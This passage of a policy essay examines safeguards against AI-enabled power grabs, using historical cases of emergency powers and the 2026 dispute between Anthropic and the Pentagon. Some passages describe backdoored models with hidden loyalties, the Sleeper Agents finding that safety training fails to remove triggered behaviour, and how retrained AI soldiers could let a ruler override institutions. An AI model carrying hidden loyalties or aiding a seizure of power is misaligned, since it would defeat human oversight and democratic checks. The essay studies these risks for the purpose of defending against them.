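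The harm had clear precedents in SHAMROCK and George W. Bush's warrantless surveillance programme, and Congress had written the mechanism into law. Only the probability was unknown, because the government kept its targets secret. When someone suggested that the government could tell a judge privately whether it was monitoring the plaintiffs, the majority objected that terrorists could then file a lawsuit to learn whether they were under surveillance.

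On June 5, 2013, the *Guardian* published a secret order that required Verizon to give the NSA daily records of its customers' calls. The source was Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor. The next day, newspapers described PRISM, which collected messages from American internet companies under Section 702. According to a court opinion that the government declassified in August, the NSA was collecting more than 250 million internet communications a year under that section.

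Large-scale surveillance of the kind the plaintiffs feared was already happening when the Court called their fear speculative. This did not prove that the NSA had intercepted their messages. The Court had also decided only who may sue, and plaintiffs need stronger evidence to sue than Congress needs to pass a law.

One of the remedies the Court relied on was also failing at the time. The majority noted that prosecutors who used evidence from Section 702 surveillance would have to tell the defendant, who could then challenge the law. The government's lawyer had assured the justices of this, but he later learned that prosecutors hadn't been notifying defendants. The first such notice came in October 2013, after Snowden's disclosures.

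Proof made a great difference. The American Civil Liberties Union, a Verizon customer, sued over the phone records within a week of the first story. In May 2015 an appeals court ruled the programme unlawful, and the next month Congress voted to end it. Reactive adaptation worked, but it depended on a leak and on courts that could still rule against the government.

The harm feared from genetic engineering never occurred. In the early 1970s, biologists learned to combine DNA from different species inside bacteria. Some worried that a common gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and spread cancer. Such an event had no precedent, nobody could estimate its probability, and nobody had shown that the bacterium could survive outside a laboratory and cause disease.

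Scientists paused the riskiest recombinant DNA experiments in 1974 and agreed on precautions at a conference in Asilomar, California, the next year. The US government issued safety guidelines in 1976. To test the danger, researchers then gave mice bacteria that carried the DNA of a mouse tumour virus, and found the bacteria far less infectious than the virus itself. The government began relaxing its rules in the late 1970s. Laboratories have since done vast numbers of such experiments without causing the epidemic that people feared. The early precautions might have helped prevent one, but they can't explain why none occurred after the government relaxed the rules.

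A lack of precedent and an unknown probability are weak reasons to dismiss a harm, because they apply to every kind of disaster before it first happens. An unproved mechanism is a better reason for caution about regulating, particularly when people can test it. But if the people a safeguard would restrain hold the evidence, as in *Clapper*, the lack of proof is a much weaker reason for caution.

An AI-enabled power grab mixes proven and unproven parts. Coups and self-coups have many precedents, and officials have already used AI to sort civil servants' emails. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to behave badly in response to a particular trigger, and found that standard safety training often failed to remove the behaviour. This result supports part of Forethought's account of hidden loyalties, but it doesn't show that such a loyalty could survive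 a determined audit, spread through several generations of models, and then control an army. Sienicki and Sienicki make the general point that evidence for one step of a catastrophe doesn't automatically support the others.

Researchers can test many steps of a coup separately, even though they can't rehearse a whole one in a laboratory. Auditors can hide loyalties in models and see how often other auditors find them. An army can give its drones unlawful orders in a simulation and record which orders they obey. Like the experiments on mice, these tests could justify stricter rules or show that some current fears are exaggerated. They are also cheap enough to start before people agree on how likely a power grab is.

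## Powers to protect democracy that incumbents turned to their own use

Some safeguards give officials extra power to act against people who might end democracy. Officials have sometimes used that power to stay in office, which is much of what Thierer fears from proposals to control AI. People have argued about such powers for at least ninety years, and there is plenty of evidence about how officials have used them.

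### Militant democracy

Karl Loewenstein, a German political scientist who emigrated to the United States after the Nazis took power, argued that a democracy may restrict the rights of people who would use those rights to abolish it, an approach he called *militant democracy*. *Militant Democracy and Fundamental Rights, I* (Loewenstein, 1937) treats fascism as a technique for gaining power rather than a set of ideas. In this account, a fascist party first uses free speech and elections to discredit the government. It wins seats and obstructs parliament, while the guards at its meetings grow into a private army. Once resistance is weak enough, it stages a coup.

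Loewenstein thought threatened governments usually fought back too late, when they already feared civil war. He therefore wanted lawmakers to block each step beforehand. By 1937, several European democracies had banned party uniforms and private armies. He was also willing to suspend basic rights temporarily, "even at the risk and cost of violating fundamental principles".

Finland offers some of the best evidence for his view. In 1930 the far-right Lapua Movement pressed parliament into passing a law to suppress communists. After members of the movement joined an armed revolt in 1932, the government used the same law to ban it, and Finnish democracy survived.

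### Who decides who the enemy is

The Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen, whom the Nazis also drove into exile, rejected this kind of self-defence. He wrote in 1932 that a democracy that asserts itself against the majority's will "has stopped being a democracy" (quoted in Baume and Ragazzoni, *The Kelsenian Critique of Militant Democracy*, 2026). He would punish violence but tolerate anti-democratic opinions, though he admitted that the line between them was hard to draw.

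Two recent critics, Carlo Invernizzi Accetti and Ian Zuckerman, add a more practical objection. Whoever decides who counts as an enemy of democracy usually holds office, and may choose a rival. In December 1936, for example, the Swiss government proposed a law banning the Communist Party by name. Loewenstein thought communism had very little chance in Switzerland, and suspected the government of fascist leanings. Public anger led parliament to rewrite the bill as a general ban on subversive movements.

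Baume and Ragazzoni reply that democratic procedures can set the limits, as when Swiss voters in 2020 extended their law against racism to cover discrimination over sexual orientation. This answers part of the objection, but an official still has to decide whom to charge after voters define an offence. Baume and Ragazzoni accept that incumbents may misuse militant measures, and cite West Germany's practice of keeping people with far-left sympathies out of government jobs.

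### Four powers and how they ended

| Power | Stated purpose | Use | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, Article 48 of the 1919 constitution | Restoring public order | Ruling without parliament from 1930, then suspending civil liberties in 1933 | The 1933 decree lasted until the Nazis' defeat in 1945 |
| India, national emergency of 1975 | Meeting a threat from "internal disturbance" | Jailing opponents, censoring the press and delaying an election | The government lost the 1977 election, and parliament narrowed the power in 1978 |
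| Turkey, emergency decrees from 2016 | Removing supporters of a failed coup | Dismissing about 125,000 public employees | The emergency ended in 2018, but an ordinary law kept some of the powers |
| Hungary, Sovereignty Protection Office from 2024 | Stopping foreign interference in politics | Investigating journalists and civil society groups | A new parliament abolished it in 2026 |

Article 48 let the president issue decrees and suspend seven basic rights, but a majority of the Reichstag, the parliament, could cancel any of these measures. When the Reichstag cancelled a set of budget decrees in July 1930, President Paul von Hindenburg dissolved it and issued the decrees again. In 1932 he issued at least 60 emergency decrees, while the Reichstag passed five laws.

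In April 1932 Hindenburg used Article 48 to ban the Nazi stormtroopers, but a new chancellor, Franz von Papen, had the ban lifted two months later. In July, Papen used the same article to take over the government of Prussia, the largest state and one of the republic's main defenders. After a fire at the Reichstag on February 27, 1933, Hindenburg signed a decree, described as a defence against communist violence, that suspended freedom of speech and allowed detention without trial. The police arrested thousands of Communists. None of the party's 81 deputies could attend in March, when the Reichstag gave Adolf Hitler's cabinet the power to make laws without parliament.

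Loewenstein blamed the Weimar Republic for defending itself half-heartedly, and he was probably right that it should have acted sooner against private armies. But the republic had emergency powers, and its defenders lost control of the offices that held them.

In India, a court ruled on June 12, 1975 that Prime Minister Indira Gandhi had broken election law, and cancelled her seat in parliament. Thirteen days later, the president declared an emergency on her advice, before her cabinet had discussed it. The authorities detained more than 100,000 people, many without trial. Parliament amended the constitution to bar courts from reviewing Gandhi's election, and in 1976 the Supreme Court ruled 4–1 that detainees couldn't challenge their detention. Gandhi called an election for March 1977, apparently expecting to win, but lost.

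The Forty-fourth Amendment, which the new parliament passed in 1978, changed the rules in detail:

- "Armed rebellion" replaced "internal disturbance" as a ground for an emergency.
- The cabinet has to give its advice to the president in writing.
- Both houses have to approve within a month, by two-thirds of those voting.
- A tenth of the lower house can force a special sitting, where a simple majority can end the emergency.
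- The government can no longer suspend the right to life and personal liberty.

No Indian government has declared a national emergency since Indira Gandhi's ended in 1977. India's reactive adaptation was very good, but it was possible only because Gandhi held a reasonably free election and accepted the result.

Turkey declared a state of emergency after a real coup attempt on July 15, 2016, in which about 250 people died. The government blamed followers of the cleric Fethullah Gülen. It argued that they had infiltrated the army, police and courts, and that ordinary procedures would leave them in place. It issued decrees with the force of law that dismissed people by name, without individual hearings. Those dismissed included academics who had signed a petition, unrelated to the coup attempt, against military operations in Kurdish areas.

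The Constitutional Court, which had two judges under arrest, declined to review the decrees. An appeals commission started work in 2017, and by the end of 2022 it had ruled in favor of about 18,000 of 127,000 applicants, or 14%. In April 2017, while the emergency was still in force, voters narrowly approved constitutional changes that gave President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan much more power.

Hungary's office was weaker than any of these. It could demand information and publish accusations but couldn't fine anyone. An American group had helped fund the opposition's 2022 campaign, which gave Viktor Orbán's government a specific grievance. Human Rights Watch's *Hungary’s Sovereignty Protection Office Abolished* (2026) describes the office as a means of targeting independent journalists, civil society organisations and academics who received foreign funding. In 2025 Orbán's party proposed letting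 the office recommend organisations for a blacklist that would cut off their foreign money, but postponed the bill after protests.

Orbán lost the April 2026 election to Péter Magyar's Tisza party. According to Xinhua's *Hungarian parliament votes to abolish Sovereignty Protection Office* (2026), lawmakers removed the office from the constitution on June 15 and voted 135 to 44 on June 30 to dissolve it. The justice ministry received the office's assets but not its functions. The law was promulgated on the night of the vote, according to Windisch's *Délelőtt megszavazták, éjjel kihirdették* (2026), and the office ceased to exist when the law took effect 15 days later.

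Tisza could abolish the Sovereignty Protection Office because it won 141 of the 199 seats, enough to change the constitution alone, according to Novinky's *Magyarova vláda zruší Úřad pro ochranu suverenity*. The same majority would let it create a similar office. Pester Lloyd's *Behördenumbau und Ermittlungen gegen ehemalige Regierungsspitzen* (2026) reports that Magyar also dismissed the head of another oversight body in June. The dismissal may well be a justified repair, but Hungarians still depend on whoever holds two-thirds of the seats to show restraint.

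### Two contested cases

On November 24, 2024, Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate who reported spending nothing on his campaign, won the first round of Romania's presidential election. The Constitutional Court confirmed the result on December 2. Two days later, the president released intelligence documents describing a coordinated TikTok campaign for Georgescu and suggesting that a foreign state was behind it. The court annulled the election on December 6, after Romanians abroad had begun voting in the second round.

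Defenders of the ruling say that undeclared money and manipulation had made a fair vote impossible, and that an annulment after Georgescu took office would have come too late. Critics say the judges, whom politicians appoint, cancelled millions of votes on thin evidence that the public couldn't test. Reporters later found that a governing party had paid for a TikTok campaign that ended up helping Georgescu. The Venice Commission, which advises European governments on constitutional law, warned against annulling elections on classified intelligence alone.

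The authorities barred Georgescu from the May 2025 rerun. The governing coalition's candidate failed to reach the second round, and Nicușor Dan, an independent, won. This counts against the harshest reading of the annulment, that it was meant to keep the governing parties in power. It still set a dangerous precedent, because a future government that loses a first round could release its own secret files to get the vote annulled.

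Germany's dispute is about a party ban that nobody has yet requested. The constitution allows the Constitutional Court to ban a party that seeks to undermine or abolish the democratic order. Only the government or either chamber of parliament can request a ban, and at least six of the court's eight judges must agree. The court has banned two parties, both in the 1950s. In 2017 it refused to ban the neo-Nazi NPD because the party was too weak to achieve its aims. This resembles Collingridge's dilemma, since a party may be too small to ban until it has millions of voters.

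n-tv's *Über 1000 Juristen fordern Verbotsverfahren gegen die AfD* (2026) reports that at least 1,051 lawyers have called for proceedings to ban the Alternative für Deutschland (AfD), a far-right party, arguing that its policies violate human dignity and democracy. Abendzeitung's *Gutachten* (2026) reports that an expert analysis of the party's programmes, motions and officials' statements rated the chances of a ban as good. In *The Case for Militant Democracy*, Pistor (2025) argues that the AfD confuses constitutional democracy with an authoritarian "people's democracy" when it complains of persecution.

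Hans-Jürgen Papier, a former president of the Constitutional Court, disagrees. After the AfD won the state election in Saxony-Anhalt in September 2026, he called an attempted ban politically unwise and said it had no chance (n-tv's *Ex-Verfassungsgerichtspräsident fordert Ende der AfD-Verbotsdebatte* (2026)). The AfD's supporters see a ban as an attempt by rivals to remove a party they can't beat, and the politicians who could start proceedings are indeed its rivals. In a May 2026 poll cited in Correctiv's *Debatte um AfD-Verbot*, 47% opposed a ban and 38% supported one.

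Defence minister Boris Pistorius wants the court to examine the AfD but doesn't expect it to ban the whole party, according to n-tv's *Pistorius und Özdemir werben für AfD-Verbotsverfahren* (2026). Germany's procedure at least makes the AfD's rivals prove their case to judges, in public, before anything happens to the party, whereas Turkey dismissed people first and heard their appeals years later.

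### Granting power and limiting it

A *power-granting safeguard* gives an official new power to act against a threat. A *power-limiting safeguard* divides, restricts or exposes power that somebody already has. One way to tell them apart is to imagine the worst candidate with a realistic chance of winning office, and ask what the safeguard would let that person do:

| Safeguard | New power for the incumbent | What a bad incumbent could do |
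|---|---|---|
| Two commanders must approve large drone deployments | None | Appoint two loyal commanders |
| A court receives copies of government AI logs | None | Withhold or falsify the copies |
| A court can ban parties | Some, if the incumbent can file the case or choose the judges | Remove a rival before an election |
| A regulator can block AI models | A lot, if the regulator answers to the incumbent | Punish one company and favour another |

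A grant of power that fails leaves the incumbent more powerful, while a limit that fails usually leaves the incumbent about as powerful as before. Vermeule's perversity argument describes an exception, in which a limit provokes the abuse it is meant to prevent. Later governments, which the grant's designers did not choose, also inherit the power. If each of ten successive governments has a 5% chance of abusing it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

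A court's power to ban parties is a power-granting safeguard, but it is limited because one body requests a ban and another decides. In 2008, six of the eleven judges on Turkey's Constitutional Court voted to ban Erdoğan's governing party, one short of the seven needed. In 2024, Thailand's Constitutional Court dissolved the Move Forward party over its campaign to change the law against insulting the king. The party had won the most seats in parliament a year earlier. Judges can therefore protect an establishment from voters even when the elected government doesn't control them.

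Whom a regulator answers to matters even more when it regulates AI models. Since *Trump v. Slaughter*, Congress can't easily make an American regulator independent by protecting its members from dismissal. Congress could instead let the regulator investigate, but require court approval for any lasting block.

Militant democracy was mainly a defence against parties trying to get into office. In *From Militant Democracy to Militant Constitutionalism*, Caruso and Stambulski (2026) ask how to defend constitutions against politicians who erode the rule of law while claiming a democratic mandate. Giving the government more power makes little sense as a defence if those politicians already run it. But limits on the government do little against a company executive who hides loyalties in AI models, so some safeguards that give the government power may still be necessary.

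### How control over AI could concentrate power

Suppose a company needs a licence to release a model. It has spent heavily on training and loses customers to rivals every week the release is delayed. An official could ask it to make the model's answers more favourable to the president, or to drop a contract term against mass surveillance, without formally refusing the licence. The James Madison Institute warns that a choke point designed with good intentions will become a political tool for a later administration.

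Reviewing models before release also gives the government access to them before the public gets it. A month's head start matters little if models improve slowly, but if AI research accelerated sharply, it could give officials something close to the exclusive access that Forethought warns about.

Centralised development would go further and merge the leading projects into one. A single project might be easier to guard against theft, and it would stop a company executive from racing ahead alone. But it would put the strongest systems under one chain of command, and no rival would have models good enough to check them for hidden loyalties.

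Emergency control most resembles Article 48. An official who could switch off any model during a crisis could cut the opposition, newspapers and courts off from AI while the police kept their access. The more the targets rely on AI for their daily work, the more damage this would do.

### The American measures of June 2026

In early June 2026, Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which the Brennan Center (2026) describes as an attempt to oversee the cybersecurity risks of the most advanced models. The order called for a "voluntary framework" under which companies would give the government access to new models up to 30 days before release, and it expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. Just Security points out that the administration couldn't lawfully have imposed licensing without authority from Congress.

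The export controls followed on June 12, leading Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The government's reason for the controls was security. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, a report from Amazon about a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safety training, apparently triggered them. Two weeks later, OpenAI confirmed that under government pressure it would first offer GPT-5.6 only to organisations the government had vetted (Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026)).

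There is a reasonable case for acting this fast, because if a model helps attackers break into hospitals or power stations, withdrawing it after months of hearings may be too late. The government also lifted the controls on Anthropic after 18 days, which suggests it wasn't trying to ruin the company.

Transformer objects that the decision was arbitrary, made without formal testing or an agreed threshold, and that it used export law for a purpose the law wasn't designed for. Because the government was already in a dispute with Anthropic, outsiders couldn't tell whether it was acting for safety reasons or because it disliked the company. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the order in practice created an involuntary approval system. NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that the order stopped too soon, but supports its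 plan for a government benchmark to measure when a model becomes dangerous.

The framework stayed secret. The administration reportedly finished it in early August, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) describes a lawsuit by the group Protect Democracy to obtain information about it. In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that the public still didn't know which models the framework covered or who had access to it.

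No public evidence establishes that the administration meant to punish Anthropic, but without published criteria, outsiders cannot compare how it treats different companies. Just Security expected courts to quickly block any permit system without a legal basis. Courts can do that only if somebody sues, however, and a company that gives in to an informal request leaves them nothing to review. In that respect, informal pressure can be more dangerous than a formal licence with a right of appeal.

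### Design rules

These cases are a poor guide to how often officials abuse protective powers, because most of them are well known precisely for the abuse. They are more useful as evidence of how checks fail, and they support several rules for power-granting safeguards:

1. Let a body that the incumbent can't dissolve, dismiss or arrest end the use of the power. The Reichstag could cancel decrees, but Hindenburg could dissolve the Reichstag.
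2. Define the trigger as conduct that outsiders can check. It is much harder to invent an armed rebellion than an "internal disturbance".
3. Separate the people who ask for action from those who decide, and require more than a bare majority for the gravest steps.
4. Require evidence about each person or company before acting, or within days if waiting would be dangerous.
5. Publish the criteria, even if some of the evidence has to stay secret.
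6. Make the power expire unless legislators renew it.

Publishing criteria can help companies avoid them. Tech Policy Press notes that developers can keep a model's training just below a computing-power threshold, so regulators also need to test what the model can do. Some companies will still find ways around the tests, but secret criteria make it much easier for officials to favour particular companies.

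American courts already have a model for such rules. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a film censor must act quickly, go to court to keep a film off the screen, and prove the case there. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) argues that any licensing of model weights, the numbers that training produces, should come with free speech protections whether or not the weights count as speech.

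Congress could let the Commerce Department block a dangerous AI model for 14 days and require a judge's approval to extend the block. The department would have to show that it treats comparable models alike, and it could not demand changes to a model's political answers. It would also have to tell Congress which agencies kept using the model while it was blocked for everyone else.

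## Whether safeguards hold against the people they bind

Rules like these help only if the officials they restrict obey them. This is the *futility objection* that Hamilton raised against bans on peacetime armies, and in full it goes like this:

1. Anyone able to seize a state with AI already has a lot of power, probably through high office or control of a leading AI company.
2. That power lets them repeal, ignore or evade most safeguards.
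3. They will do so before the seizure, because that is when the safeguards are in their way.
4. Safeguards therefore restrain only people who were never going to seize power.

The second step is the most doubtful. A president planning to seize power doesn't yet have a dictator's powers, and has to remove the safeguards while judges, officials and suppliers can still refuse to help. Constitutional theorists have long asked whether they will refuse.

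### Why limits ever hold

James Madison doubted that written limits could do much alone. In *Federalist* No. 48 (1788) he called them "parchment barriers" and pointed out that Pennsylvania's legislature had repeatedly violated the state's constitution. In No. 51 he proposed giving each branch of government both the means and a personal motive to resist the others.

The political theorist Jon Elster compared adopting a constitution to Ulysses having his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), he largely gave up the comparison, because people who write constitutions often want to bind others, and because a society has nobody outside itself to enforce the limits it adopts.

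In 1997, the political scientist Barry Weingast proposed a model of how citizens can enforce limits on their ruler themselves. In it, the ruler abuses one group of citizens and needs the others to tolerate the abuse. The groups can stop the ruler only by acting together.

A simplified model shows why coordinating resistance is difficult. Suppose an abuse does 3 units of harm to its victims, and resisting does 1 unit of harm to those who resist, whether or not it works. If the victims think the other group will join them with probability *p*, resisting prevents 3*p* units of harm on average, so it is worthwhile only if *p* is above 1/3. The other group might be the next target, but it has less to lose, perhaps 1.5 units, so it will resist only if it thinks the victims will resist with probability above 2/3.

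A clear written limit makes both groups more confident, because everyone can see when the ruler has crossed it and knows that others can see it too. In South Korea in 2024, for example, soldiers and lawmakers didn't have to debate what the constitution required, because it states that a majority of the Assembly can end martial law.

AI could break this mechanism. If a ruler's AI soldiers and officials reduced the success rate of joint resistance to 30%, the victims would save at most 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 units on average by resisting. That is less than what they would lose by resisting, so they would give in however clear the rule was. Safeguards based on coordination therefore have to prevent a ruler from becoming that independent of human support.

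The law professor Daryl Levinson argues in *Parchment and Politics* (2011) that limits last when they have political support from powerful groups that benefit from them or have made plans that depend on them. This fits the 1970s reforms, where the institutions with their own staff and regular work outlasted the reporting deadlines. His argument also suggests testing any new safeguard by asking who would lose a job, money or influence if it disappeared.

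### Four kinds of safeguard

Safeguards on AI differ a lot in how easily somebody can remove them:

| Safeguard | Who can remove it | How quickly | How visibly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Congress and the president together, or Congress alone with two-thirds of both houses | Usually months or years | Very, unless the executive secretly reinterprets or ignores it |
| Contract term | Both parties by agreement, or a customer who changes supplier | Days to months | Often not at all, unless one party objects in public |
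| Company policy or published model rules | The company's leaders | A day | Easy to see if the company publishes every version, but private exceptions may stay hidden |
| Technical enforcement, such as training a model to refuse | Whoever can retrain or replace the model | Hours to months | Hardly at all without outside testing |

A president can evade even statutes, which look like the strongest safeguards. George W. Bush got around FISA for years with a secret legal theory. Technical enforcement doesn't need anyone's cooperation when an order is given, which is when a frightened official might give in, but a few engineers could remove it without telling anyone.

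The four kinds are therefore most useful together. A statute could require military AI to refuse certain orders, a contract could let outside testers check that it refuses them, and the supplier could publish the rules it trained the model to follow. A president who wanted drones that would obey such orders would then have to change the software and hide the change from the testers.

### Making removal costly and conspicuous

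Forethought answers the futility objection by arguing that safeguards can be useful even if they can be removed. If removing one takes time and attracts attention, the attempt can serve as a warning while institutions still work.

They also reply that many people who would take an easy chance to seize power wouldn't spend years creating one. Suppose a president loses an election and has an army of robots that refuse to act against the legislature. Retraining them might take weeks and require engineers who could talk to reporters, and by then the president may be out of office. If the robots obeyed any order, the president could decide on election night to stay in power.

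Several safeguards can together be a serious obstacle. If a leader has to remove five, and each removal independently has a 20% chance of provoking resistance that stops the plan, the chance of removing all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

The weakest part of this calculation is the assumption that safeguards fail independently. A leader who removes one safeguard without consequences shows everyone that resistance is unlikely, which makes the next removal easier. Public visibility doesn't protect a safeguard either, unless someone is willing and able to act on the warning. Trump's dismissal of the inspectors general stood, although it was public and a judge found it unlawful.

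### How the Pentagon tried to remove two contract limits

The dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War shows in unusual detail what happens when a powerful customer wants a safeguard removed. Rita Lin, a federal trial judge in northern California, recounts the history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The terms for the department allowed some uses that were off limits to ordinary customers, including offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

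For a long time, these two limits caused no trouble. The department gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. That autumn the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two limits.

On January 9, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. On February 24 he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the terms. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would label the company a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without its limits on use.

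Amodei refused on February 26. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then announced the supply-chain designation and said that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. He signed the designation on March 3.

These two limits depended on the contract alone. Anthropic couldn't see the department's prompts, and couldn't alter or shut down a model once the department had it. If officials had quietly used Claude for mass surveillance, Anthropic might never have found out. The department instead asked Anthropic openly to give up the limits, which warned the public in a way that a secret breach would not have.

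### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth relied on two laws, which sent the case to two courts. Section 3252, which Congress passed in 2010, lets the secretary exclude suppliers from sensitive military computer systems. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 gives a similar power in broader terms. Only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, can review its use against a company.

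| | Section 3252 | 2018 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions, or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" a system |
| Ruling | August 27, 2026, for Anthropic | September 25, 2026, for the government, 2–1 |
| Does openly enforcing a contract limit count? | No | Yes |
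| Why the government acted, according to the court | To punish Anthropic's public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |

Lin held that Section 3252 concerns covert attacks, so a company that openly insists on contract terms isn't an "adversary". She also found that Hegseth had skipped the law's safeguards. He was supposed to explain to Congress which milder measures he had considered, but his letters didn't discuss any. The department's rules required a risk assessment from its intelligence under secretary, but the assessment came from Emil Michael, the official negotiating with Anthropic.

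Lin then ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic's speech. Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had grown partly because of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". On March 4, the day after the formal designation, he told Amodei by email that they were "very close" to a deal, which is hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage. The government's best answer was that it acted only after Amodei refused the contract term, although he had advocated AI safety for years.

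Lin also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). By then the government had conceded that no statute allowed that order. But Lin accepted that the department could choose its own suppliers, so her ruling did not require it to keep using Claude or accept the two limits.

The D.C. Circuit read the 2018 Act much more broadly. CCIA, a technology trade group that backed Anthropic in court, reports in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to allow it. Neither definition requires a bad motive, so on this reading a company that shapes its model not to do certain tasks can be a risk even if it does so openly and for good reasons.

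According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority responded to Anthropic's point that it had no remote off switch by saying that Anthropic trains every new version and the department can't keep using models "trapped in amber". The judges also held that any failure to give Anthropic advance notice was harmless, because it had a chance to respond afterwards and Hegseth rejected its arguments in June.

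Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She inferred from the words around "manipulate", such as "sabotage", that Congress meant deliberately subversive and deceptive acts. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between agreeing to the secretary's demands and becoming a national security threat.

The majority's reading is possible because the Act refers to "any person" and attaches no motive to "manipulate". But its breadth is a problem because many software suppliers restrict what customers may do and design their products accordingly, so the secretary could threaten many of them. Congress passed the Act to keep saboteurs out of government systems, but it now also works as a power-granting safeguard that an official can use against a supplier's limits on the government.

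The majority saw "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law, so both rulings can stand for now. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* (2026) predicted that the court would probably grant it, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

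### Who should set the limits

The government's main argument is that voters elect the president, who appoints the secretary of war with the Senate's consent, whereas nobody elected Amodei. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. The D.C. Circuit's majority agreed at least that the president and the secretary must decide "how best to balance the competing risks" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

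A commander who relies on Claude during an attack also needs to know that it will keep working. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, criticised Lin for giving too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. The department said that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a sensitive operation, reportedly the January 2026 capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael took this as a sign that the company might disable its software. But Amodei told the department before the designation that Anthropic did not object to that use, and Lin found no evidence that the company had tried to interfere.

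Anthropic replied that it wasn't asking to approve operations. It thought Claude wasn't reliable enough to run weapons without human control. It also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was never written to address. For example, agencies can lawfully buy some location records from data brokers, and AI could combine these with other purchased records to track millions of people. Amodei offered several times to help the department move to another supplier.

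"Any lawful use" is a strong limit only if the law is strong. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explains that the main rule on autonomous weapons is department directive 3000.09. It doesn't ban such weapons, but requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The secretary can change the directive and has 30 days to tell Congress, so the official whom the law is supposed to restrain can rewrite much of what it requires for autonomous weapons.

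This supports a third view, that Congress should decide. As of April 2026, members had introduced bills on the department's use of AI models or their reliability, but Congress had not legislated on either. It could write the directive into law, require more reporting, or refuse to fund particular uses. A statute would have the democratic authority that Anthropic lacks and would bind every supplier, but a president who wants fewer limits can veto it.

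### What the dispute says about acting in advance

The strongest support the case gives to Forethought's reply is that the contract limits made their removal conspicuous. The department needed months of negotiation, a public threat and two legal theories, and the company went to court. Without the limits, the public might not have learned what the department wanted to be free to do.

Removal was also expensive, but mostly for Anthropic, which says the designation cost it billions of dollars in business. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation during the case. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military procurement during a conflict (Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The department had given its staff 180 days to remove Claude, and that period ended about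 three weeks before the court decided the case. A safeguard deters a powerful customer much less if the supplier loses money by defending it.

The limits also covered only one supplier. Within hours of the February announcement, OpenAI announced its own deal with the department. Amodei dismissed the safety measures in that deal as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff, though he was not a neutral judge of a competitor. Whether or not those measures worked, Anthropic's refusal couldn't stop the department from getting a capable model elsewhere.

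The dispute is good evidence about how a contract limit fares under pressure from a determined government. It is weaker evidence about statutes, which a secretary can't cancel by changing supplier, and about technical limits, which Anthropic wasn't using to enforce these two terms. It also didn't test safeguards against a coup. The court record contains no evidence that Trump or Hegseth planned to use Claude to seize power, and the department isn't publicly known to use any leading AI model in autonomous weapons. A government can want unrestricted tools simply because it dislikes suppliers telling it what to do.

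The Anthropic case also doesn't prove the futility objection, because the courts stopped the broadest punishments and Anthropic survived and kept its terms. But if the majority's reading of the 2018 Act stands, the next company may give in privately, and then there wouldn't even be a warning.

### Whether a private veto concentrates power

Hegseth's complaint about unelected executives deserves an answer even from people who support Anthropic's two limits. Forethought's list of likely usurpers includes the heads of AI companies, and a future executive could use the same kind of contract to stop the army from defending the legislature against the company's drones.

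A right to refuse is less dangerous than a power to command. Anthropic could decline to sell Claude for autonomous weapons, but it couldn't order the army to do anything. A refusal becomes more like a command if the company can withdraw the model during a crisis, or if the army has no other supplier. A chief executive could then demand something in return for keeping the model running.

Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic had suggested the department phone it in real time for exceptions to the two limits. This would give an Anthropic executive the discretion to decide in the middle of an operation whether to help. A fixed term that both sides know beforehand may be stricter, but it gives the executive much less power.

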